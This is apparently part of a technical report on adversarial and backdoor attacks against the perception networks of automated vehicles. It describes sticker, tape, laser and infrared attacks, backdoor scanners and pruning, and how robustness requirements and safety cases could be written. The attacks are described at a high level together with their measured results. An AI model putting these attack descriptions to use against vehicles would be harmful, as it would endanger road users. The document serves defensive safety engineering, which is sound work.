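*Backdoor scanners* search a finished network for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards the same answer. Jin and colleagues ran two of them on five backbones with dormant backdoors, and neither flagged any. After fine-tuning, one scanner flagged one of the five networks but identified the wrong class. A newer scanner, made for the CLIP family of models, flagged all five compromised CLIP models and allowed a repair that cut the attack's success rate to about 2%, with 95% accuracy on ordinary images. However, an attacker can test a backdoor against published scanners before releasing it.

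ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes *pruning*, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, as a defence against attacks during training. The experiments give only weak support for this. Pruning the fine-tuned satellite network cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the attack's success rate to 48%. Han and colleagues also found that pruning failed to remove their lane backdoors.

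The report also recommends light retraining on protected local data alongside pruning. Dunnett and colleagues tried fine-tuning alone, with 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the detectors still missed over 40% of signs with the trigger. Using more clean data might lower that rate, but it would require more than the light retraining the report recommends.

Training from scratch on trusted data is certain to remove a supplier's backdoor because it discards the supplier's weights. However, it is expensive and may lower accuracy if the trusted dataset is much smaller. A partial alternative is to train the suspect network to imitate a reference backbone of known origin. In Jin's tests, this cut the attack's success rate to 0.3%, and the rate rose to only 7% after further fine-tuning. When the reference was a pruned copy of the suspect network, the rate rose to 25%.

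### Where the controls fit in the standards

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a customer and a supplier agree on who does which part of the cybersecurity work. For a backbone or a labelled dataset, this agreement could require signed hashes, a list of data sources, the right to audit the labelling, and prompt notice if a source is found to be poisoned. Security staff used to buying software may not think to ask for the last three. A car maker that downloads a free backbone has no supplier to sign an agreement with, so it has to do all the checking itself.

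ISO 26262 covers *tool confidence*, which concerns whether a development tool could introduce an error, or fail to detect one, without anyone noticing later. Labelling software, training programs and converters deserve a poor rating, since hardly any later step would catch a few dozen wrong labels. Engineers usually gain confidence in a tool by running it on known cases, but a tampered tool can work correctly on all of them. They would also have to check the tool's signature and origin, which is security work.

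The same standard lets a company qualify an existing software component for reuse by showing that it meets its requirements. This process suits a backbone poorly because, according to ISO/IEC, the training data take the place of a specification in machine learning, so there is no list of required behaviours to test against. The company could measure accuracy on a test set instead, but every backdoor described above is designed to pass this test.

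Clause 10.3.5 of TR 5469 comes closest to joining safety and security engineering. It calls for control of the data throughout the model's life, including provenance, access rights and quality measures, through a process similar to the one ISO 26262 has for configuring software. It also warns that attackers design poisoning to get past local tests, and that renting outside computing power raises the risk. An earlier clause on test and training data includes reviewing the credibility of the source to make sure that nobody has maliciously altered the data. All of this is guidance, as are the remedies in Clause 10.3.5. The draft European standard prEN 18282 also has measures against poisoning, but from the security side.

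| Control | What it can establish | Closest existing process |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | The file has not changed since someone signed it | Supplier agreement, ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Provenance record and bill of materials | Where the data and weights came from | Clause 10.3.5, ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| Check of labelling, training and conversion tools | The tools work correctly on known cases | Tool confidence, ISO 26262 |
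| Accuracy test of a backbone | It performs well on ordinary images | Component qualification, ISO 26262 |
| Backdoor scan | The scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it looks for | None |
| Training from trusted data | The supplier's weights play no part | None |

Even all six together leave some chance of a backdoor, so a safety engineer also has to plan for one. An independent laser scanner would help, as it does against patterned coats, but only if its supply chain is independent too. *MOBA* (2025) planted a backdoor in laser-scanner detectors by poisoning a small part of their training data. A contractor who labels the data for both sensors could poison both sets so that both detectors miss the same person.

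## Field tests, incidents and surveys of practitioners

A camera network is only one part of a car, and the rest of the car may correct its errors or make them worse. Even an attack that works on the whole car harms nobody unless someone has a reason to use it. Benchmarks don't cover the rest of the car or attackers' motives, but a few teams have tested attacks on real vehicles, and incident records and surveys give some idea of what attackers do.

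### Demonstrations on Teslas

In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers in the middle of a lane, and Tesla's Autopilot steered the car into the oncoming lane. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the team had at first judged the lane recognition to be robust, presumably because Tesla trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. That training may have made the attack possible, since a system that follows faint or broken lines is more likely to follow a few stickers. Engineers who improve performance on worn markings, as ISO 21448 encourages, could cause the same problem without noticing.

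The Keen researchers also took control of the steering by another method. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* reports that Tesla fixed that weakness in a software update but called the sticker attack unrealistic.

In 2020 the security company McAfee stuck a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to speed up. The test showed a failure at the level of the whole vehicle, but it involved only one manufacturer's cars, so it gives little evidence of how common such weaknesses are.

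### Sticker attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models from several makers. They set up stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking garage and drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. The signs had stickers meant to hide them from the car. The team made the stickers with three published methods and two publicly available types of network, without any knowledge of the cars' software. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations of car, sign and sticker three times.

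The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved a stop sign and the same car, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attackers did not know the target model. However, one of the two successful methods had originally scored 18.9%, so a commercial car can be easier to fool than a research model.

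A run counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The tests therefore show failures of sign recognition, but not how a car that brakes for stop signs would have behaved.

The tests also included only three runs per combination. An attack with success rate *s* fails all three runs with probability (1 − s)³, which stays above 5% until *s* reaches about 63%. Wang and colleagues doubt that more runs would have changed much, since no combination gave mixed results.

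They suspect that many attacks failed because the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A false sign only has to be detected once by such a car, but a sticker that hides a real sign has to work during the whole approach.

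Let *x* be the chance that the attack works during a stretch of road just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let *m* be the number of such stretches in the approach. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

hiding a sign: x^m

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, an attempt to hide a sign succeeds 3% of the time and an attempt to create a false one succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to outdoor measurements of white-box attacks on research models. The success rates of the three hiding methods fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. One method for creating false stop signs had a success rate of 88% under the formula.

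Memory protects against missed signs but makes false ones more dangerous. A safety team that adds it to handle patched stop signs would also have to consider the car braking on a fast road for a stop sign that isn't real.

The test results only weakly support memory as the explanation, though. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that the stickers fooled did remember signs. The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful, as it was for the sticker on the airport's "No Entry" sign.

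The low speed may have made the cars look safer than they are. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away and memorises it after one second. It has about 13 chances to memorise the sign at 5 mph and about two at 35 mph. If the attack works 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives a 25% probability of hiding the sign at 5 mph and 81% at 35 mph.

### Lasers, infrared light and projectors

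A lidar, the laser range sensor on many self-driving cars, measures distance by timing reflected pulses. An attacker can overwrite its readings with a stronger laser to hide a real object or create a false one. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did this from the roadside with a device that tracks the approaching car (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*).

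| Attack | Vehicle | Speed and distance | Result | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a pedestrian | Car with a lidar on its roof | 60 km/h, laser up to 110 m away | At least 96% success until 20 m from the pedestrian | Object detection only |
| Hiding an inflatable car | Research vehicle driving itself | Up to 5 km/h, from 40 m | Collision | **Whole vehicle** |
| Creating a ghost wall | Research vehicle driving itself | Up to 15 km/h, from 40 m | Vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted | **Whole vehicle** |

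A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, so one relying on this lidar alone could not have stopped in time. But the collision happened at walking pace, with open-source driving software and an older type of lidar, and the team did not test a self-driving vehicle at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

Ghost objects are easier to prevent. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* quotes Sato as saying that the attacks that create them work only on first-generation lidars, because newer ones vary the timing of their pulses or check for a pattern in them. Sato and colleagues designed an attack that hides objects and is meant to get around the pattern check. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time from more than 40 metres away, but only half the time at 20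 to 30 metres. The attack's effect at the shorter distance may be smaller than that, since the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time there without any attack.

Some cars also use lidar to work out where they are. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes tests on ground vehicles in which a laser shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, with all three popular positioning methods tested.

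These results suggest that a laser scanner may not fully protect against patterned coats and patched signs. The scanner still helps, because an attacker would have to defeat both sensors, and the equipment to do so is costly.

Attackers can also use light against cameras. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), researchers shone invisible infrared light onto a traffic sign and drove past it at 10 and 30 km/h, starting from 30 metres away. They did not show that the attack works on a commercial car's own system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a test in which a projector adds false lane lines or obstacles to the scene.

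*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attempt to use adversarial patches to lead a car to a destination of the attacker's choice, with a physical test on a hobby-size car. *SoK* (2026), a review of 20 kinds of attack on vehicle perception, concludes that comprehensive tests in moving, real-world conditions are still lacking.

### Incident records

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. The database has an entry on the Keen Lab stickers, *Incident 159*, but its editors have downgraded it to an "issue" because it does not meet their criteria for an incident. The search is now almost four years old.

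Criminals attack learned perception when it pays. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) describes a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. The attackers obtained $77 million by turning stolen photographs into deepfakes that passed the check. Attacking a vehicle's recognition of stop signs offers no obvious way to make a similar amount.

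How reassuring an empty record is depends on how many attacks would come to light. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million hours in a year and nobody records an attacked sign. If every encounter came to light and encounters happened at random, the true rate would be below about

3 / (3 × 10⁸) = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

with 95% confidence. If only one encounter in a thousand came to light, the limit would rise to 10⁻⁵. This is 50 times the rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that used up the whole safety target in the earlier example of a hazard rate under attack.

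The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but a low share is plausible. A network that misses a patched sign reports no error, and most cars that drive through a junction without stopping don't cause a crash. If there is a crash, the sticker may be gone before an investigator arrives, or may look like ordinary vandalism. Public databases also include only events that someone has described publicly. Recall files cover a vehicle defect and its remedy, but may not mention what exposed the defect.

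Even a complete record would cover only past attacks, which are a poor guide to future ones.

### Surveys of people who build models

Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems, detect attacks and respond to them. According to Raff and colleagues, the organisations came from 11 industries, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

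Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They recruited respondents first from their own contacts and then by direct message in online machine learning communities, and offered no payment. Twenty-four respondents said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning, while six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave no usable answer.

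Two of those five concerned self-driving vehicles. The respondents reported image recognition errors that led to dangerous path planning, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Because they could not confirm an attack, the count of five may be too high.

Another reply described poisoning. Staff who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. They resemble the dishonest labelling contractor in the lane detection experiments, though their motive was much more ordinary.

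The survey also shows that practitioners disagree on the boundary between security and safety. Six respondents considered evasion relevant but did not see it as a security issue, and one of them suggested that it might be a case of overfitting. Grosse and colleagues conclude that their participants conflate security and safety.

The sample is a poor guide to safety engineering because the largest sectors were healthcare and IT security, and the most common jobs were machine learning engineer, researcher and data scientist. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined because they lacked knowledge or exposure, or thought the topic irrelevant to their work, so the respondents were probably more interested in attacks than their colleagues were. Some also rated a made-up attack as highly relevant, which suggests the ratings of concern are noisy.

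Later work has tried to explain the low concern. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that companies may worry little because they give outsiders little access to their models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which includes interviews with industry professionals, cites earlier research in which practitioners put functionality ahead of security. Limited access should reassure car makers less, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign, and the two successful attacks on a commercial car needed no access to its network.

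### Rare attacks and foreseeable ones

Apruzzese and colleagues make the best-supported case that adversarial inputs matter less in practice than in research. They argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their own expertise. In the phishing study that NIST describes, most of the pages the detector was uncertain about were simply unlike its training data. To evade Facebook's spam filter, an attacker has to get past several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques.

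Apruzzese considers whether real attackers compute gradients, the calculation behind most white-box attacks, and answers "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise notes that there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against a system that detects network intrusions.

But this argument applies mainly to sophisticated methods. McAfee's tape required no gradient calculations at the roadside, and a sticker can endanger a pedestrian however it was designed. The lesson for safety engineers is to test crude alterations as well as optimised ones.

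Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build robust models. They prefer cheaper controls, such as requiring users to register, retraining often enough that attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of predictions. This is good advice for an online service, but a car maker cannot require everyone who puts an object beside a road to register, and checking predictions later cannot prevent a crash that has already happened. None of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues review involves a vehicle.

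They also make exceptions for governments, targets that offer attackers a high reward, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. A supplier that sells one perception network to several car makers fits the last exception.

The strongest reason to expect few adversarial attacks on signs is that anyone who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign instead. This also deceives human drivers, needs no knowledge of machine learning, and works on every make of car. Adversarial patches would appeal mostly to someone who wants automated cars in particular to fail. Sato and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might want to damage the reputation of self-driving services.

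Safety engineers still have to address adversarial stickers, because their standards call for finding hazards before anyone is hurt. IEC 61508 also requires them to consider foreseeable malevolent action, however rare. In one test, stickers of a published design hid a stop sign from a production car on every run, so the car's maker would find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. The field evidence justifies testing complete vehicles at road speed and keeping records detailed enough to distinguish an attack from an ordinary detection failure, but it does not yet justify defenses that greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary signs.

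## Writing robustness into safety requirements and assurance cases

Someone has to define what counts as passing before a car maker can test its vehicles against stop signs with adversarial patches. A requirement that the camera be "robust against attacks" leaves the assessor to guess which attacks, how strong they may be and how often the car may fail. The standards mostly leave those choices to the developer, and the draft prEN 18282 probably does the same with acceptance criteria.

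### An audit of a traffic sign network

In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues turned a vague requirement into one an auditor could check. The team came from the car supplier ZF, a testing company and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They wrote 50 general requirements for AI in vehicles and tried three of them on a network that classifies German traffic signs.

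One requirement, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error", is too vague to audit as written. The team therefore chose accuracy as the measure of performance, more than 90% as the threshold and heavy rain as the worst case. The network failed, with 79% accuracy on 2,580 images with simulated rain. When the team replaced the rain with a white-box attack, accuracy fell to 21%.

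The attack result is harder to interpret than the rain result. The team gives the attack's limit as 0.3, without a unit. If this is the permitted change to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, it is nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and an undefended network should get almost nothing right. The standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 0% even at the smaller limit. The 21% result therefore suggests that the team either measured the change differently or used a weak attack, and an assessor would need to know which.

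The same network passed another of the three requirements, a check that its decisions depended on the sign and not on the background. Passing that check evidently did not protect it against the attack.

### A weak and a strong requirement

A weak requirement for the braking camera might read: "The stop sign detector shall be robust to adversarial inputs." The table gives a stronger version for a driverless car. The numbers are invented, and a real project would have to justify each one.

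| Part | Strong version |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car enters a junction without stopping at a stop sign |
| Attacker | Has the network's weights and knows its defences; can reach the sign, but not the car's electronics or its map |
| Permitted alterations | Printed patches or tape on up to 20% of the sign's face; people can still read the sign |
| Operating conditions | 20 to 60 km/h, day and night, dry and in rain |
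| Metric and threshold | With the most effective alteration found, the car stops in at least 99% of approaches, at 95% confidence |
| Attack methods | Crude alterations, published attacks and an adaptive attack; 60 working days by an independent team |
| Retest | After any change to the network, camera, conversion tool or map; after a new attack or a suspicious field report; at least once a year |

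Naming the hazard in a safety requirement matters because some wrong outputs are much worse than others. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than misreading it as 70 mph. Naming the hazard also lets the car meet the requirement with the help of a map, even if the network misses the sign.

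A weak robustness requirement would let a supplier test against an attacker who knows nothing about the network, which is too optimistic for a product on public sale. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher assumed an expert attacker when they analysed a research vehicle, partly because an attacker can buy the car and practise on it.

The limit on alterations covers stickers, which a limit on faint pixel changes would exclude. The range of speeds matters because a car that stores detected signs in memory may pass a test at walking pace but fail it at 60 km/h.

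The metric is based on the most effective alteration because attackers can choose their patch. If one of 20 patches works every time, the car withstands 95% of the patches but fails whenever an attacker uses that one.

Stating the attack methods and the effort keeps a weak test from counting as a good result. The retest conditions cover changes that can look harmless. In a worked example from *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

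The safety case also needs requirements for ordinary signs, because a network that brakes for everything could meet this one. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres, and to report a non-existent one in less than 1% of images. As with input detectors, a 1% limit per image still allows hundreds of false detections an hour, so other software would have to filter most of them out.

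### Who owns the requirement

The safety team is best placed to set the threshold, because it knows how severe a missed stop sign is, and the security team is best placed to define the attacker. Neither part means much without the other, because a 99% threshold may be easy to meet against someone with a roll of tape and impossible to meet against an expert who has the model's weights. If each team could change its own part freely, a project that was running late could turn a failed test into a pass by weakening the attacker, while still claiming to meet the 99% threshold.

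The safety team should probably own the whole requirement, since it comes from a safety goal and failing to meet it should block the car's release. AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) supports this. It treats a security requirement as a safety requirement for the model only if the requirement affects how safety-critical the model's output is, and resistance to a patch that hides a stop sign clearly does.

The security team would keep control of how the attacker is defined, and both teams would have to approve and retest any change to either half. Safety engineers may not be able to judge whether an attack was strong enough, so the testers should report to the security team or to an outside laboratory. The engineers who train the network should not control either half.

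### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the car fails to stop with probability *p*, and *n* independent test approaches all succeed. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Three thousand approaches without a failure therefore support a claimed failure rate just below 0.1%. With one failure, the team would need about 4,700 approaches to support the same rate, and with two failures about 6,300. Supporting a rate of one in ten million would take 30 million approaches without a failure.

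The tests have to be independent, so 3,000 images from 60 approaches are closer to 60 tests.

Redundancy can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's method, gives the example of a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated chance that the car doesn't brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only whether the car brakes would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

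An attacker can undo much of this saving. Suppose the sensor with no misses is the camera, and a patterned coat makes it miss the pedestrian every time. The car then brakes only if both other sensors detect the pedestrian, and the chance that it doesn't brake rises to about 0.5%, roughly 450 times the original estimate. The 1,000 encounters were good evidence about ordinary pedestrians, but none of them involved such a coat.

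The same limit applies to the 3,000 approaches, because the 0.1% rate holds only for inputs from the distribution that the team tested. An attacker deliberately uses inputs outside that distribution. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) observes that existing arguments for numerical safety targets rest mainly on statistical testing, and warns that ignoring use outside the intended scope can lead developers to overestimate safety.

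Adding random patches to the tests does not solve the problem. Suppose one patch in 2,000 works. A team that tries 3,000 random patches has a 22% chance of finding none that work. If it finds none, it would correctly report a success rate below 0.1%. An attacker with a copy of the network could find a working patch after about 2,000 random tries on a computer, and sooner with a better search.

### Attack tests and formal bounds

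A test with the strongest known attack gives an upper limit on robustness. If the attack succeeds on 38% of images, the network's robust accuracy on those images is at most 62%. It may be much lower, because a better attack could succeed on more images, as better attacks did against the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. If the attacks in a test fail, the developer can claim only that those attacks, with that much knowledge and effort, did not succeed.

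A formal bound gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. If a certified method proves that no permitted alteration changes the answer for 40% of the images, robust accuracy is at least 40%. Combined with the upper limit of 62%, this puts the true figure between 40% and 62%.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Alagarswamy and colleagues describe its first part, a 2021 technical report, as background on existing methods. The second part covers formal methods. A developer who cites the series still has to choose the alterations and the threshold.

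A team can also combine formal and statistical evidence. Suppose it draws 3,000 images at random from the operating conditions and proves that the network is right for every permitted alteration of each one. It can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the same holds for at least 99.9% of images from those conditions, though no current detector comes close to this result. The claim covers any permitted alteration an attacker might choose, but the attacker can still choose an unusual junction or time of day.

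The proof must also cover changes that matter on the road. Hawkins and colleagues note that proving a network robust to pixel changes below 0.06 on one image gives little information about its performance in rain. Paterson and colleagues prefer to model a condition such as fog and prove how much of it the network tolerates. In principle, a team could do the same for any pattern confined to a fifth of a sign's face. But Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that proofs of robustness to small changes do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial products.

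| Evidence | What the developer may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random tests, no failures | Failures are rarer than 0.1% in the tested conditions | Inputs that someone chooses in order to cause a failure |
| Strongest known attack fails | These attacks fail, at this level of knowledge and effort | Better attacks |
| Formal bound | No alteration within the limit works on these images | Larger alterations and other images |

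For the strong requirement, an independent team would first search for the most effective alteration and then test it in new approaches. If the car stopped in all of 299 approaches, the result would support the 99% threshold. That many approaches are feasible on a test track, but the claim covers only the alterations that the team found.

### Security-informed safety cases

Developers present such evidence in an assurance case, which links each claim about the system to the evidence through an explicit argument. A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety.

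Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, examined how attackers affect the safety case for a device such as an infusion pump. The case's top claim is that the device delivers its service acceptably, now and in the future. They asked how security would change each supporting claim.

Several of their changes suit learned components well. The case should describe the attackers explicitly and argue that the system does not leak information that helps them. For a neural network, that information would include its weights. The claim that the delivered device matches the evaluated one becomes more important, as it does for a downloaded backbone. Developers also have to consider that a tool might deliberately hide a problem. They have to allow for attackers improving and controls weakening in the claim about the future, which may shorten the equipment's useful life.

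The argument therefore covers attacks throughout, but the example is a conventional device. The method shows where a claim about adversarial patches belongs in the argument, but not how to support it.

PAS 11281, a 2018 British code of practice on how security affects vehicle safety, applies similar ideas. Stroud (2026), in *PAS 11281*, lists this guidance alongside a code for railways. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher tried one step of the PAS 11281 risk assessment on their research vehicle. They used a Hazop, in which a team goes through each data flow, asks how it could deviate from what the designers intended, and works out the consequences. They included malicious acts among the possible causes.

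They found credible threats to the learned components if an attacker could modify their inputs or outputs. One recommendation was to check that the camera feed is active and the image quality is good, but an image of a sign with an adversarial patch on it would pass both checks. A data-flow Hazop or a TARA can miss this attack unless the team also treats the road scene as an input.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers templates for systems with learned components, including one for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt an argument. A newly published patch attack would be a natural defeater for a claim of robustness. Recording it as one would force the developer to answer it or withdraw the claim.

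### AMLAS and its successors

AMLAS is guidance that sets out a six-stage method for building the safety case of a learned component. It always requires robustness, which it defines as performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, and gives flooded roads and sensor failure as examples. Attacks appear only in the last stage, where "adversarial behaviours" are one of several possible sources of erroneous inputs that developers must log and plan for. AMLAS therefore treats attacks mainly as a problem for the system around the model.

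AMLAS also assumes that the wider safety process has found the right requirements. If the hazard analysis left out attacks, a developer could complete every stage of AMLAS without addressing them in the assurance case.

The worked example by Paterson and colleagues is a stop sign detector, which is similar to the braking camera. Their robustness requirement covers rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and signs that are up to half hidden, but the example does not include an attacker. A detector that recognises signs half hidden by mud or branches could still fail when a patch covers a fifth of the sign, because the patch's pattern has been optimised against the network.

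The example also starts from the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck. The justification is that the driving scenes are similar, but this doesn't rule out a backdoor in the truck's network.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. Its example is a delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and rarely hit an obstacle. These requirements don't involve an attacker either.

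Borg and colleagues' safety case for SMIRK follows AMLAS and excludes attacks from its scope. BMW's framework does not use AMLAS. It aims to reduce risks from faults, performance limits and incomplete specifications, so attacks are also outside its stated aim.

### ANSI/UL 4600 and recent templates

ANSI/UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. Alagarswamy and colleagues list it among the standards without specific guidelines for AI, whereas Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner say it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities. Both can be right if the standard identifies these vulnerabilities but doesn't specify a test for them. An assessor could then ask the developer to address adversarial inputs in the safety case, but the developer would still choose the attacks and the threshold.

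*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about generative AI and software agents. It treats adversarial probing as a continuing source of new failure modes that change what the safety case has to cover. It also proposes connecting claims to live measurements to keep the case current. For a braking camera, this would work better for false alarms, which the car can record, than for missed signs.

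| Method or case | Treatment of attack |
|---|---|
| Security-informed safety case, 2013 | **Argued**, for a conventional device |
| Hazop on the research vehicle | **Argued** as a cause of hazards, through data flows |
| AMLAS | **Left mostly to the surrounding system** |
| Stop sign and delivery vehicle examples | **Assumed away** |
| SMIRK | **Out of scope** |
| BMW's framework | **Outside its stated aim** |
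| ANSI/UL 4600 | **Named** as a weakness, according to Pavlitska and colleagues |

A safety case can reasonably exclude attacks if a security case covers them and the safety case refers to it. Without that reference, a reader could take a claim such as "the detector satisfies its robustness requirements" to cover adversarial patches.

### One merged case or two linked ones

A merged assurance case puts safety and security claims into one argument. Its main advantage is that conflicts between them are easy to see. If hardening the network against attack makes it miss more ordinary signs, both effects appear under the same top claim, and someone has to decide which matters more. Separate cases can each look complete while relying on the other. The safety team might assume that the security team has dealt with adversarial patches, while the security team leaves the network's accuracy to the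 safety team.

The main argument against merging the safety and security cases is that their evidence goes out of date at different rates. Measured failure rates for a brake valve remain useful for years if the design doesn't change, but a test against adversarial patches can lose its value the day someone publishes a better attack. A car maker that reviewed its attack evidence every three months over a 15-year vehicle life would do so 60 times. Reissuing the complete safety case each time would be expensive, and the reviewers would probably stop reading it carefully. A merged case would also expose details of unfixed weaknesses to everyone who needs to read the brake evidence.

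Detailed advice on the choice is recent. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) notes that there was little guidance on structuring a joint argument and provides a framework for one. According to the club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, guidance on evaluating risks that involve both safety and security is still in progress. For health software, ISO's specification *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) already provides requirements and guidance on assurance cases for both safety and security.

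Two linked cases seem better for the braking camera, provided they share the claims that concern both teams. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud suggest sorting issues by whether they concern only safety, only security, or both. Brake wear would go in the safety case and theft of customer data in the security case. The two cases would share the claim that the car stops at a patched sign. The strong requirement would define that claim, and both teams would approve it.

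That claim should have an expiry date and the same retest conditions as the requirement. The security team would then have to renew it or report that it no longer holds, and the rest of the safety case could stay unchanged.

The car maker also has to decide in advance what to do if the claim lapses while the cars are on the road. Otherwise, it will have to decide after an attack appears, while the cars are still driving through junctions. It could slow the cars near junctions where the map shows a stop sign, restrict them to certain roads, or switch off driverless operation until it has installed and tested a new network.
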